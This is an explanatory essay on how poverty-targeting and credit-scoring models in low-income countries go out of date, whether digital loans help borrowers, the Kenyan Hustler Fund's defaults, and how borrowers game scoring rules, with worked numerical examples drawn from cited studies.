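The check takes a government nearly as much work as starting again. Measuring an exclusion error of about 50% with the same precision requires 384 poor households. If 29% of households count as poor, a random survey must reach about 1,300 households to find 384 poor ones, slightly more than the number of people interviewed in Afghanistan.

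## How quickly do these models go out of date?

A government can survey 1,300 households to find out how well its poverty model works this year. By next year, some of those families will have lost a job, had a baby or bought a phone, and the model will fit them less well, even in the same country.

### Six countries, 2008 to 2019

Researchers know most about how proxy means tests age. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) used surveys from four African countries and found that errors started at 42.4% and rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. The published version is one page long. A full draft from September 2023, marked preliminary, covers six countries and finds the same yearly rise, starting from 37%.

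For the draft, Aiken and colleagues used surveys that revisited the same households three to five times. They fitted a linear regression to predict consumption from survey answers, using three-quarters of the households in one round. They used it to rank the other quarter by predicted consumption, based on answers from the same round, and compared that ranking with the households' actual consumption in a later round. The error is the share of the poorest 30% of households that a programme would miss if it enrolled the 30% ranked poorest.

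| Country | Households | Error when everything is fresh | Rise per year without updates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 1,575 | 23% | 1.3 |
| Ghana | 3,393 | 31% | 2.2 |
| Nigeria | 1,237 | 35% | 1.9 |
| Uganda | 1,041 | 44% | 3.9 |
| Ethiopia | 3,169 | 44% | 2.2 |
| Tanzania | 424 | 45% | 0.8 |

Governments aim to reassess households every two or three years but usually manage it every five to eight (Aiken, 2024, *Targeting Social Protection Programs with Machine Learning and Digital Data*). If the average error rises by 1.7 percentage points a year, it would go from 37% to about 45% after five years and 51% after eight. Even after eight years, the test would still do better than choosing people at random, which would miss 70%.

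The country figures are less solid than the average. Tanzania's come from only 424 households. They also cover eleven years, compared with six in Uganda, and accuracy falls more slowly as the gap gets longer, which may explain part of the difference between the two. All the figures leave out households that dropped out of a survey or formed after it began, so the true decline is probably worse. (The draft also contradicts itself on another measure. In the introduction, the share of variation in consumption that the test explains falls by nine points a year, but in the results it falls by six.)

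More complex models don't solve the problem. Gradient boosting, the family of methods that includes XGBoost, started with an error about two points lower than the regression's, but its error rose slightly faster, by 1.9 points a year.

### Old records or an old formula?

Both the household data and the formula in a proxy means test go out of date. The register of households' answers may still list a fridge that the family has sold. The formula's weights come from a survey that may date from when owning a phone was still a sign of wealth.

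To separate the two, Aiken and colleagues combined answers from one round with a formula from another and checked the predictions against consumption in a third. If *d* is the age of the answers in years and *f* the age of the formula, the extra error in percentage points is roughly

1.85*d* + 0.65*f* − 0.15*df*.

Old answers do about three times as much harm per year as an old formula, which makes sense given how fast households change. The draft cites a study in Rwanda in which 99.9% of households had at least one different answer after four years, and 87% had a different number of members. Kenya's health insurer collects new answers when people register, so using a 2021 survey mainly makes its formula old.

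The ageing of the answers is closer to concept shift, though Aiken and colleagues call it covariate shift. The formula keeps receiving the same recorded answers, but they now correspond to a different level of consumption.

Because of the last term in the equation, the formula's age adds less error as the answers get older. When the answers are *d* years old, each extra year on the formula adds 0.65 − 0.15*d* points, which falls to zero at about four years and four months. With five-year-old answers, a five-year-old formula adds 8.75 points of error and a brand-new one adds 9.25. The half-point difference is too small to take seriously, but the equation gives no reason to expect replacing only the formula to help at that stage.

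Suppose few people had phones five years ago, and everyone has one now. A new formula will give phones almost no weight, because owning one no longer separates rich from poor. But the old register still records who had a phone when phones were rare, and the old formula makes better use of that information.

### How often is it worth updating?

Re-interviewing every household on the register costs about $31 million in a typical country, while a new sample survey for the formula costs about $1.3 million. After adjusting for local prices, these costs come to $13.31 and $3.33 per household on the register, according to the draft. A government has to weigh them against the benefits that go to the wrong people because the test is old.

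With these costs, the equation above gives the following yearly totals per registered household if the government always updates both parts together. The benefit levels come from three programmes in 2015.

| Time between updates | Benin ($20 of benefits) | Togo ($69) | Republic of the Congo ($1,163) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $16.6 | $16.6 | **$16.6** |
| 2 years | $8.6 | $9.1 | $22.0 |
| 3 years | $6.0 | $7.1 | $31.7 |
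| 6 years | $3.7 | **$6.1** | $59.5 |
| 10 years | **$3.1** | $6.5 | $82.8 |

Aiken and colleagues advise most programmes to update every one to three years, including ten of the thirteen national systems they list. They recommend ten years for Benin, six for Togo and four for Ghana, because the programmes there pay so little that frequent surveys would cancel out the savings. For these countries, the usual gap of five to eight years isn't obviously a mistake.

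One objection is that this method counts every dollar paid to a household just above the cutoff as wasted. The draft also includes a method that values money more the poorer the recipient is and subtracts survey costs from the benefits. Under that method, updates should be even more frequent.

### Phone records in Haiti

The draft suggests that when a proxy means test is six or more years old, a government might do better to choose people by their phone records. In earlier work, a fresh proxy means test beat phone records by about ten points, a lead it would lose after six years. But this assumes the phone model is fresh, and phone habits change too.

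Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024), in *Time Is (Not) Money*, tested how a model that predicts wealth from phone records performs as it ages. They started with a 2018 survey of Haitian households, phoned the participants again in April 2021, and matched both sets of answers to records from the country's largest phone company for 505 people. For each period, they calculated 998 features, such as how many phone towers a person used on weekdays, and trained a gradient boosting model to predict a wealth index based on 14 household assets.

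| Model | Wealth it predicts | Correlation with actual wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2018 data | 2018 | 0.44 |
| Trained on 2018 data | 2021 | 0.37 |
| Trained on 2021 data | 2021 | 0.32 |

In the results of Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues, the old model scored 0.05 higher than one trained on the new data, yet they write in their abstract that it was 15% to 30% less accurate. That range seems to describe how far the old model fell from its own earlier score, a drop of 16% in correlation and 32% in the share of variation explained.

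Retraining on up-to-date data should not normally make a model worse, so the retrained model's lower score most likely reflects an unfair test. To score the 2018 model on 2018 wealth, the researchers held back a fifth of the people at a time and predicted their wealth from the rest. They then refitted the model on everyone and apparently used that version for 2021, so it had already learned from the same 505 people whose wealth it was predicting. Someone who was rich in 2018 and had the same habits and possessions in 2021 would be easy to predict. The retrained model did not have this advantage, because the researchers scored it on people they had held back from training.

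The sample is also small. With 505 people, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, so the 0.05 gap may be due to chance. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) found that models based on phone data in four other countries improved rapidly as the sample grew to 1,000 or 2,000 people and kept improving beyond 4,000.

The fairest comparison is between the two models tested on people left out of training, which scored 0.44 in 2018 and 0.32 in 2021. That drop is harder to attribute to chance, and an outdated model can't explain it because both were newly trained. It suggests that phone records had become less informative about wealth.

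One possible reason is that people have moved from phone calls to internet apps such as WhatsApp, for which phone companies record little more than the amount of data used. Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues found correlations with wealth of 0.11 to 0.52 using calls alone and −0.01 to 0.14 using mobile data alone, so this move could make the models much less accurate. Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues had not yet tested this in Haiti. Internet apps evidently haven't made phone records useless everywhere, because models using all types of phone data still reached correlations of 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire in 2023 and 0.42 in Malawi's cities in 2024.

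The wealth data may also have become less accurate. Interviewers visited people in 2018 but phoned them in 2021. The share reporting electrical appliances rose from 25% to 54%, which is surprisingly large for a period that included a pandemic, and some of the increase may come from people understanding the question differently over the phone. Only 41% of the poorest fifth in 2018 were still in the poorest fifth in 2021. Real changes in wealth would not by themselves lower a retrained model's score, as long as phone use changed too, but survey errors would lower any model's score.

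A better experiment would train one model on a group's 2018 data and another on the same group's 2021 data, then test both on other people's 2021 data. Without that comparison, the Haiti study can't show how much accuracy a government loses by not retraining. It also provides little evidence about the poorest phone users, because wealthier and better-educated people were more likely to remain in the sample.

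### When a shock arrives

The proxy means tests lost accuracy gradually, but the surveys behind that finding ended before the pandemic. A lockdown or a war can make a model badly wrong within weeks, and updating it with new answers to the same questions may not help.

How quickly models go out of date matters for survey-to-survey imputation, which governments use to estimate national poverty between full consumption surveys. In low-income countries, those surveys happen about once every seven years. Statisticians train a model on the last full survey, then ask a new sample of households 10 to 20 quick questions and use the model to predict their consumption from the answers.

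Most of the usual questions concern things that change slowly, such as housing and education. Write *X* for these features and *Z* for something that changes quickly, such as whether the family can afford meat. Suppose consumption is

*y* = *a* + *bX* + *cZ* + error.

A model trained without *Z* learns how much families with each value of *X* consume on average in ordinary times. If a lockdown then lowers *Z* by an average of *δ* but doesn't change anyone's house, true consumption falls by an average of *cδ* and the prediction stays the same. A neural network can learn a more complicated relationship between houses and consumption, but its prediction won't change either, because its housing data is the same.

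In *Survey-to-Survey Poverty Monitoring under Economic Shocks* (2026), Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu trained a linear regression, a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network on one survey and used each to predict poverty in a later one. They did this with and without questions whose answers change quickly, such as whether the household had eaten meat or sugar in the past week. The results below come from the World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis*, a summary by the same researchers.

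| Country and period | Actual poverty rate | Predictions without fast-changing questions | Regression with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, COVID-19 lockdowns | Rose from 18.5% to 21.9% | A fall | 21.2% |
| Afghanistan, 2011/12 to 2016/17 | Rose from 38.3% to 54.5% | 34% to 43% | 53.3% |
| Rwanda, 2005/06 to 2010/11 | Economic growth | All four models did well | Not needed |

With the extra questions, the regression captured about four-fifths of the rise in Uganda and over nine-tenths of the rise in Afghanistan. The more complex models had no consistent advantage. In Rwanda, housing and possessions improved along with consumption, so the questions about these slow-changing items were enough. The pattern is convincing but covers only three countries, and the researchers are extending the work to more than 50. Iska and Tariq (2026), in *Survey-to-Survey Poverty Monitoring under Economic Shocks*,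 reran the code for the World Bank and reproduced every result, which rules out a calculation error but doesn't show that other countries would follow the same pattern.

A small example shows why the extra questions work and when they would fail. Suppose 20% of families who ate meat last week are poor, and 60% of those who didn't. In a normal year 70% of families eat meat, so poverty is

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60% = 32%.

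In a crisis only 30% do, and poverty rises to 48%. A model that uses only data on roofs still predicts 32%, while one that uses data on meat correctly predicts 48%. As with Malawi's maize, recording the missing feature turns concept shift into covariate shift.

Now suppose meat disappears from the shops because of a cattle disease. Many comfortable families stop eating it, so poverty among those who ate no meat drops to 40%. The true rate is 34%, but the model still predicts 48%. Yoshida and colleagues state formally that the link between the new question and consumption has to stay the same. For a poverty rate, the spread of consumption around each prediction must also stay the same, because a wider spread can push more families below the line without changing the average. They also warn against using foods that people buy more of as they get poorer, which can bias the estimate.

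How much a shock matters depends on what the model is used for. If a crisis cut every household's consumption by 20%, the households' ranking would stay the same, so a programme for the poorest 30% would choose the same people. But an insurer that charged a percentage of predicted income would overcharge everyone by 25%.

Phone records change every day, but so far the evidence that they can detect sudden hardship is discouraging. In the four countries that Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues studied, predictions from phone records correlated at 0.20 to 0.59 with household assets but only 0.04 to 0.17 with food security. The researchers had just one survey per country, so they couldn't test whether phone records reveal that a family has fallen into poverty.

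### Lenders who retrain every month

Borrowers supply a lender with new labels all the time, so it doesn't need to wait years for a consumption survey. One large Kenyan bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that it updates its models for existing customers monthly for every type of loan. The start-up Moonshot updates its models less regularly and relies more on assumptions about borrowers' psychology, which seems risky given how badly its first assumption turned out.

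Updating a model can be quick. High (2023), then Tala's senior director of data science, wrote in *Tala's new era of agile machine learning model delivery* that the company's data scientists needed a day or two to retrain a model on newer data, remove a feature or add one they had already tested. High gave no figures on whether the faster updates made the scores more accurate.

Even monthly retraining can't keep up with a sudden change. If a lender makes 30-day loans and counts a borrower as a defaulter after 90 days overdue, it takes 120 days to learn whether a new loan has defaulted. A model retrained on 1 July 2020 could use only loans made by 3 March, before most COVID-19 lockdowns began. Counting people as defaulters after a week overdue would shorten the wait but include many who were merely late.

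Old loans in the training data cause a further delay. In the Kisumu example, the default rate among steady traders rose from 5% to 15%, past the lender's break-even rate of 9.1%. Suppose the lender retrains every month on the latest twelve months of labelled loans, with equal numbers from each month. After two months of new labels, the model's estimate is

(10 × 5% + 2 × 15%) / 12 = 6.7%,

so it keeps lending at a loss. The estimate doesn't pass 9.1% until the fifth month. Training on only the latest three months would reduce this to two, but with a quarter of the data the estimates would be less reliable.

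COVID-19 should have been a good test of how quickly credit models go out of date, but lenders in these markets have published very little about how their scores performed. *Inside Microlender Tala's Big Bet On Global Expansion* describes emergency measures that Tala took when the pandemic hit its customers in the Philippines in March 2020, and reports that lending was back to its earlier level after a year. That doesn't show whether the scores stayed accurate, because a lender can survive with a bad model by cutting its loans or lending only to customers it already knows. Its default rate may even improve. To measure the damage, a lender would have to compare the defaults predicted by its scores from just before the lockdowns with the actual defaults, separately for new and returning borrowers. Payment holidays would complicate this, because a borrower with permission to pay late doesn't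 count as a defaulter.

### When retraining helps

*Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) compares three options: retraining the model, keeping the old one, or recalibrating. Recalibrating means estimating a correction and applying it to the old model's predictions. It costs less than collecting a full set of new data, but the correction is uncertain.

| What has changed | Example | What to do |
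|---|---|---|
| The answers on file | A family has sold its motorbike | Ask again |
| The overall level, but not the ranking | Defaults double among both safe and risky borrowers | Recalibrate on a small random sample |
| What a feature means | Cheap solar panels reach poor villages | Retrain on new outcomes |
| Something that no feature records | A breadwinner loses a job but keeps the house | Add a feature and retrain |
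| The source of a feature | Customers stop using ordinary calls | Find other data and retrain |

The fourth case is easy to miss because retraining appears to fix it. If statisticians ran a full survey during the crisis in the meat example and retrained the roof-only model, it would correctly estimate poverty at 48%. But it would raise every family's estimated risk and could not identify which families had stopped eating meat, so an aid programme would send money to much the same houses as before. When the crisis ended, the model would overestimate poverty until the next survey.

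A government can't wait until a crisis has begun to add the missing question, because a model can only learn how eating meat relates to consumption from a survey that recorded both, and the last full survey may be years old. The World Bank's researchers therefore want every full survey to include a few questions whose answers change quickly, even in years when nothing seems wrong.

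## When is a system pursuing the wrong goal?

Retraining keeps a lender's predictions of repayment up to date, but it can't help if repayment is the wrong thing to predict. To show that a wrong goal has led to specification gaming, an investigator needs three things:

1. the stated objective, meaning the quantity that developers trained or rewarded the system to raise;
2. the intended outcome, meaning what they hoped to achieve by raising it;
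3. separate measurements showing that the objective rose and the outcome did not.

Many harmful systems don't meet this test. Malawi's drought model missed most of the people affected, so it did badly even on its own objective. Other systems do what their owners want at somebody else's expense. If a lender wants profit and its software earns it from people who would have been better off without a loan, the lender's interests conflict with its customers', but the software is working as intended. The distinction affects who will fix the problem, because designers have their own reasons to correct a system that games their objective, while a profitable lender may change only if a regulator makes it.

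### How a harmful loan can look like a good one

Digital lenders usually train their models to predict repayment, but the public case for their loans is that borrowers benefit. The Center for Financial Inclusion, a research organisation, argues that such models learn whether people are willing to repay, not whether they can afford to. Someone who skips meals to repay gets the same label in the training data as someone who repays comfortably.

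Suppose Akinyi and another trader, Baraka, each borrow 10,000 shillings to buy stock, at a fee of 1,000. Akinyi sells her stock for 11,500. Some of Baraka's stock spoils, and he sells the rest for only 8,000. He repays late, with a penalty of 800, and covers the shortfall by selling a bicycle worth 5,000 for 3,800.

| | Akinyi | Baraka |
|---|---|---|
| Sales from the stock | 11,500 | 8,000 |
| Paid to the lender | 11,000 | 11,800 |
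| Lender's gain | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Borrower's gain or loss | +500 | −5,000 |
| Label | Repaid | Repaid |

A model trained on repayment counts both loans as successes, and a model trained on profit would prefer Baraka.

Pressure to repay also changes the labels the model learns from. Suppose 15% of traders like Baraka default when the lender sends polite reminders, but only 7% do when it threatens to phone their relatives. The lender breaks even at a 9.1% default rate, so the threats turn an average loss of 650 shillings per loan into a gain of 230, ignoring late fees. After retraining, the model will approve people it used to refuse, even though they can't afford the loan any better than before.

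The Center for Financial Inclusion suggests that lenders define overindebtedness and check how borrowers fare after taking a loan. It argues that lenders probably already hold enough data to spot customers who have several loans at once.

### Blacklists and debt collectors

By 2020, credit bureaus had blacklisted roughly 390,000 Kenyans who owed less than two dollars. Debts this small are easy to explain from the terms of M-Shwari, a phone-based bank account, which Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri (2019) describe in *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*. M-Shwari's first loans were often as small as 100 shillings, or about a dollar. A borrower who missed the 30-day deadline got another 30 days to repay and was charged a second 7.5% fee. After 120 days, the bank reported the debt to a bureau.

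A borrower listed for an unpaid debt stays listed for seven years, according to a senior Kenyan official whose online talk Mwesigwa and colleagues attended. That is a severe penalty for a debt of two dollars, and the lender's model has no data on the loans that other lenders later refuse them.

The evidence on debt collection is mostly descriptive. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite accusations that Kenyan lenders shame borrowers publicly. Innovations for Poverty Action's research review, *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit*, found reports of debt stress, hidden prices, overcharging and predatory collection. These reports are good reason for regulators to act, but determining whether borrowers as a group would be better off without the loans requires comparing them with similar people who didn't borrow.

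### Do borrowers end up better off?

Three studies make that comparison. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared M-Shwari customers just above and just below the credit score cutoff. Customers never saw their scores, so the two groups should differ only in access to loans. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, 2022) had a Nigerian lender approve a random half of the applicants in their trial, whatever their scores. Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues (*Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being*, 2024) studied a Kenyan lender that had approved some rejected applicants at random to test its scoring model.

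| | M-Shwari | Nigerian lender | Kenyan app lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| People studied | 4,136 | 1,618 | 5,023 borrowers, 4,352 refused applicants |
| Average loan | $4.80 | $15 (first loan) | $36 |
| Fee | 7.5% for 30 days | 15–22% a month | 15% for 27 days |
| Time until outcomes measured | 18–24 months | About 3 months | About 5 months |

Nearly 90% of the M-Shwari households had recently suffered a shock such as an illness or a lost job. About 68% of those just below the cutoff had given up some spending as a result, and the share was 6.3 percentage points lower among those just above it. Access to loans had no detectable effect on savings or assets, and interest equalled only about 1.2% of borrowers' consumption.

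The estimated 6.3-point benefit is imprecise. Björkegren and colleagues report a standard error of 3.0 points, which gives a plausible range of about 0.4 to 12 points. The estimate is also surprisingly large for such small loans. Being above the cutoff raised the share of people who took any M-Shwari loan by 24 points. If the whole benefit went to these extra borrowers, the loans kept about a quarter of them from cutting back. Some of the benefit may have gone to people who would have borrowed anyway but could now borrow more, but the true effect is probably still towards the lower end of the range.

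In Nigeria, access to a loan raised subjective well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mainly by reducing symptoms of depression. Björkegren and colleagues point out that cash transfers many times larger have a smaller effect on average. They found no significant effect on income, spending, resilience or women's economic power, and could rule out large effects in either direction. Being offered a bigger first loan made no detectable difference. They report the same pattern in the published version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (2025).

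Borrowers' opinions were favourable too, and 94% said they didn't regret borrowing. But three months is a short time, and 46% of the money lent was still unpaid when interviewers called, so many borrowers had benefited from a loan without yet bearing its full cost. Only 3.4% of the 46,937 people in the trial were included in the analysis. The lack of a measured effect on resilience doesn't contradict the M-Shwari result, because when the researchers used that study's measure, their margin of error was about 13 points either way, which easily includes a benefit of 6.3 points.

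Chen and colleagues report the largest gains. Borrowers had 20.8% higher monthly income than refused applicants and were 23.5% more likely to have work. Borrowers' phones also showed larger transactions and more travel.

The trouble is that the lender recorded these outcomes only when someone applied for another loan, and it didn't let defaulters apply. The study therefore leaves out the borrowers most likely to have been harmed. This could produce an apparent benefit even if the loans did nothing. Suppose half of all applicants see their incomes rise by 20% over the next few months and half see them fall by 20%, with or without a loan. If half of the borrowers whose incomes fall default and disappear from the data, the average change among the rest is

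(50 × 20% − 25 × 20%) / 75 = +6.7%.

Refused applicants have no loan to default on, so their average stays at zero if they are equally likely to reapply whatever happens to their incomes. With income swings of 60%, the false gain would be 20%.

Chen and colleagues matched borrowers with refused applicants who had similar scores and applied at similar times, but matching can't correct for the defaulters missing from the data. They also found similar results for transactions and travel, using data that the app collected even if people didn't apply again. This check is more convincing, although it misses people who deleted the app and doesn't cover income or employment. People reported their incomes on loan applications, where they had a reason to exaggerate. Some benefit is plausible, but the evidence for a 20.8% rise in income is weak.

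Innovations for Poverty Action concluded that the average borrower in the causal studies had gained modestly in well-being but not economically, and had not been harmed. That is a fair reading of the M-Shwari and Nigerian results. But an average can obscure outcomes for people like Baraka, just as the average effect of the AI business adviser in Kenya obscured losses among weaker businesses.

The studies also cover fairly restrained lenders. The Nigerian lender charged no late fee, and the one Chen and colleagues studied didn't contact defaulters' friends and family. Lenders that use threats have little reason to share their data with economists, so there may be no comparable evidence about the worst of them.

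Chen and colleagues describe a study in Malawi in which teaching customers about a lender's late fees increased demand for its loans, so borrowers are not simply unaware of the cost either.

### Kenya's Hustler Fund

Kenya's government launched the Hustler Fund in November 2022 to lend to people whom banks and lending apps turned away. A first loan is 500 shillings, due in 14 days, at 8% interest a year. An engineering manager at a telecom company told Mwesigwa and colleagues that existing credit scores excluded most of the population, so the designers left out two common predictors, sports betting and the money flowing through an account. President William Ruto announced that the fund would not report defaulters to credit bureaus.

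The manager put the fund's repayment rate at "well below 40%", compared with about 60% for mobile loans in general. This is one person's estimate, and published figures vary widely. The Kenya Human Rights Commission's *Failing the Hustlers* (2025) gives a default rate of 68.3%. *Contrary to KHRC, Hustler Fund is a roaring success* (Kaino, 2025), written by a member of the president's communications staff, gives a recovery rate of 83.3%.

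The commission's figure dates from December 2022, when the first loans had just fallen due. It apparently reflects the worst day of a week in which the repayment rate ranged from 32% to 59%. The figures also differ because some are shares of borrowers and others are shares of the money lent. Mwanaspoti's *Over half of Hustler Fund borrowers default, bad loans hit Sh11bn* reports that more than half of borrowers were in default but only 21% of lending was classed as bad.

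Suppose 60 people each borrow 500 shillings once and never repay, while 40 people each take and repay five loans of 900 shillings. Then 60% of borrowers have defaulted, but the fund has lost only 30,000 of the 210,000 shillings it lent, or 14%. The Hustler Fund's figures are similar. The Star (2026) reports 19 million borrowers in default, about two-thirds of the 28 million people the fund has reached. *MPs demand names of defaulters as Hustler Fund unpaid loans hit Sh12.5b* (Thiong'o, 2026) reports 12.5 billion shillings unpaid out of 83 billion lent, or 15%.

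Most of the bad debt seems to date from the fund's first months. By June 2023 it had lent 32 billion shillings, of which about 11 billion was unpaid. Over nearly three more years it lent another 51 billion, but the unpaid total rose by only about 1.5 billion. Late repayments on old loans may partly explain why the rise was so small. People Daily reports that auditors also found officials had closed 386,735 accounts that still owed 377.5 million shillings, but that amount is too small to affect this comparison. All these figures are approximate, because the auditor-general couldn't give an opinion on the 2022/23 accounts when documents were missing.

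A scorecard can reduce defaults only if the lender uses it to refuse people or lend them less. The fund was open to every adult citizen, 16.6 million people signed up in under three weeks, and first loans were already tiny. Even if the missing features had improved the scorecard's predictions, fewer early borrowers would have defaulted only if the government had been willing to turn more people away.

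Weak penalties probably mattered more. After the deadline the interest rate rises to 9.5% a year, so keeping 500 shillings for another month costs about 4 shillings. The fund also freezes the accounts of people who don't pay, but the commission says borrowers can avoid this by switching phone companies.

But the lack of blacklisting can't be the whole explanation. The Kenyan lender that Chen and colleagues studied stopped reporting defaulters in April 2020, under a pandemic relief measure, and its overall default rate was 5%. They don't give separate rates for before and after the change. The lender chose its borrowers more carefully, and it let people who repaid borrow larger amounts.

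The size of the loans may matter as well. When the start-up Moonshot first lent 500 shillings at a time to strangers, with no election promise involved, its repayment rate was only about 20%. Some Hustler Fund borrowers may have thought of the money as a gift from a new president, and the telecom manager said the businesses behind the fund saw it as "a political promise". But borrowers do repay some government loans. The commission reports average repayment of 92% at Kenya's Women Enterprise Fund and 78% at its youth fund, although these often lend to groups, whose members can press one another to repay.

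Some borrowers may also have defaulted because of hardship. When officials proposed writing off more than 6 billion shillings in Hustler Fund loans, the auditor-general told MPs there was no proof that the borrowers were untraceable or unable to pay, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *No evidence to support Sh6 billion Hustler Fund write-off*. It is therefore unclear how many couldn't pay and how many chose not to.

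The fund could investigate these explanations better than most lenders, because it has repayment records for millions of people whom other lenders would have refused. It could test how well betting and account data predict default in a sample of early borrowers. It could also measure how much penalties and rewards matter by introducing each of its new policies in randomly chosen areas first. The government plans to tie loan recovery to national identity numbers, according to Radio Generation's *Oparanya admits hustler fund defaults as State turns to ID-based recovery system*. Beja (2026), in *State introduces incentive to boost Hustler Fund repayment amid growing defaults*, describes a programme that offers business training to selected borrowers who repay well.

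### Which cases meet the test?

The clearest case of specification gaming is a leaf classifier. Mohanty and colleagues trained a network on PlantVillage's photographs to diagnose sick plants, but its accuracy fell from over 99% on held-out photographs to 31.4% on photographs from elsewhere. Noyan's eight-pixel test suggests that the network had learned shortcuts unrelated to disease. Some of the drop may instead come from ordinary differences between the two sets, and the outside test used only 121 images.

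The Jakarta delivery bonus also meets the test if the bonus scheme counts as the system, since the count of completed trips could rise without any journeys taking place. But drivers found the loophole, not software.

The Hustler Fund does not meet this criterion. Its designers wanted wide access and got it, at a cost in unpaid loans that they could have foreseen. They also hoped to create jobs and help small businesses grow. The commission found no measurable effect on either, but without a comparison group it can't show that the fund failed to help.

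Digital lending for profit involves an ordinary conflict of interest between lender and borrower. The lender mainly wants to get its money back with a fee, and a model that predicts repayment helps it do so. The same model could be pursuing the wrong goal if the lender has also made borrowers' welfare one of its goals, perhaps in return for development funding. But the causal studies don't show welfare falling as repayment improves. They mostly cover people near or below the cutoff for a loan, so they provide little evidence about the borrowers with the highest scores.

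In Nigeria, loans seemed to improve well-being more for unemployed people, whom many lenders would consider poor risks. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison. If the difference held up in a larger trial, lenders that choose customers by predicted repayment would be refusing some of the people whom a loan helps most. A lender that already approves some applicants at random could test this by surveying everyone in the experiment a year later, including those who defaulted.

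## What happens when people learn how the system decides?

A lender can pick the right goal, train a good model and still lose money once its customers work out what the model rewards. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, retell a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Strategic manipulation also includes ordinary customers honestly adapting their behavior. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, wanting a bigger loan was one of the top five reasons people gave for saving in their mobile-money accounts.

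### Why a good predictor stops working

High mobile-money inflows predict repayment because brisk trade produces both. That link weakens once traders inflate their inflows, as Akinyi did with her sister's help.

Suppose 40 of every 100 applicants trade briskly, have high inflows and default 5% of the time. The other 60 trade slowly and default 20% of the time. If 20 of the slow traders start passing money back and forth, the high-inflow group grows to 60 people, and its default rate becomes

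(40 × 5% + 20 × 20%) / 60 = 10%.

That is above the lender's break-even rate of 9.1%, so the lender goes from gaining an average of 450 shillings per loan to losing 100, even though no trader has become less likely to repay. Economists call this Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

### Predicting how people will respond

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight try to work out the response in advance. Their rule is linear, so with two features a person's score is

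*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂.

Each person has a natural level of each behaviour, *n*, which is what they would do if nothing depended on it. Moving away from that level costs them

½*c*(*x* − *n*)²,

where *c* is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. Because the cost is quadratic, each further step costs more than the last. People keep going until the next step costs as much as it earns, which happens at

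*x* = *n* + *b*/*c*.

Doubling a feature's weight therefore doubles the faking, and doubling its cost halves it.

An ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error at people's natural behaviour. The "strategy-robust" version minimises the average of

(*y* − *a* − *b*₁(*n*₁ + *b*₁/*c*₁) − *b*₂(*n*₂ + *b*₂/*c*₂))²,

which is the squared error after everyone has responded to the rule. If faking cost everyone the same, all scores would rise equally and the lender could simply lower *a*. The difficulty comes from people who find faking easier than others do, because a high score may then reflect either a good borrower or a skilled faker.

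Suppose Akinyi's lender wants to set each trader's credit limit at what she can safely repay. It uses her weekly inflow and her number of regular customers, both measured in standard deviations. The two are unrelated, and each standard deviation above average on either, if not faked, justifies another 1,000 shillings of credit. Half of the traders never fake anything. For the other half, *c* is 250 shillings for inflow and 4,000 for customers, and an extra shilling of credit is worth a shilling to them.

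Under the ordinary rule, a faker adds four steps of inflow and a quarter of a step of customers, which raises her limit by 4,250 shillings. If the lender cuts everyone's limit by half that amount, honest traders get 2,125 shillings too little and fakers still get 2,125 too much.

| Rule | Shillings per step of inflow | Shillings per step of customers | Typical error once traders know the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
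| Ordinary regression | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,010 |
| Same, with every limit cut by 2,125 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,125 |
| Inflow left out | 0 | 970 | 1,010 |
| Robust | 385 | 910 | 740 |

(The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.) The robust rule cuts the weight on inflow by more than 60% but barely changes the weight on customers. Leaving inflow out altogether does worse, because inflow still carries some information about trade. On data from before anyone faked, however, the robust rule would have been off by 740 shillings in this example, while the ordinary rule would have made no errors.

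Retraining works badly here. Once traders have faked their inflows, a new regression cuts the weight on inflow from 1,000 shillings to 153. Traders then gain little from faking, so inflow becomes informative again, and the next regression raises the weight to 883. The one after that lowers it to 194. In a three-feature simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the weights were still fluctuating after a thousand rounds, and each new rule looked accurate on the latest data but did badly in use.

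They chose the numbers in that simulation to show how much damage manipulation can do. When they simulated retraining with their Kenyan data, the retrained rule came close to the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse again. Four rounds could still be expensive for a lender that has to wait months to see who defaults.

### Paying people to change their habits

To use the method, a lender needs to know *c* for each behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues measured it with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, by putting an app on the phones of 1,557 people. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and location. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid cash rewards instead.

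In some weeks participants got the same reward whatever they did, which showed how they normally behaved. In others the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The researchers used the size of people's response to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost (US cents per action squared) | Extra actions a week for one cent each |
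|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The last column is *b*/*c*, with one cent worth about one shilling. Texts are by far the easiest to change. Björkegren and colleagues say incoming communication is harder to change than outgoing, which is clear for calls but hardly true of texts. The estimates are rough. A direct comparison of weeks with and without the reward gives 24.5 extra texts for each cent of reward, with a standard error of 16.

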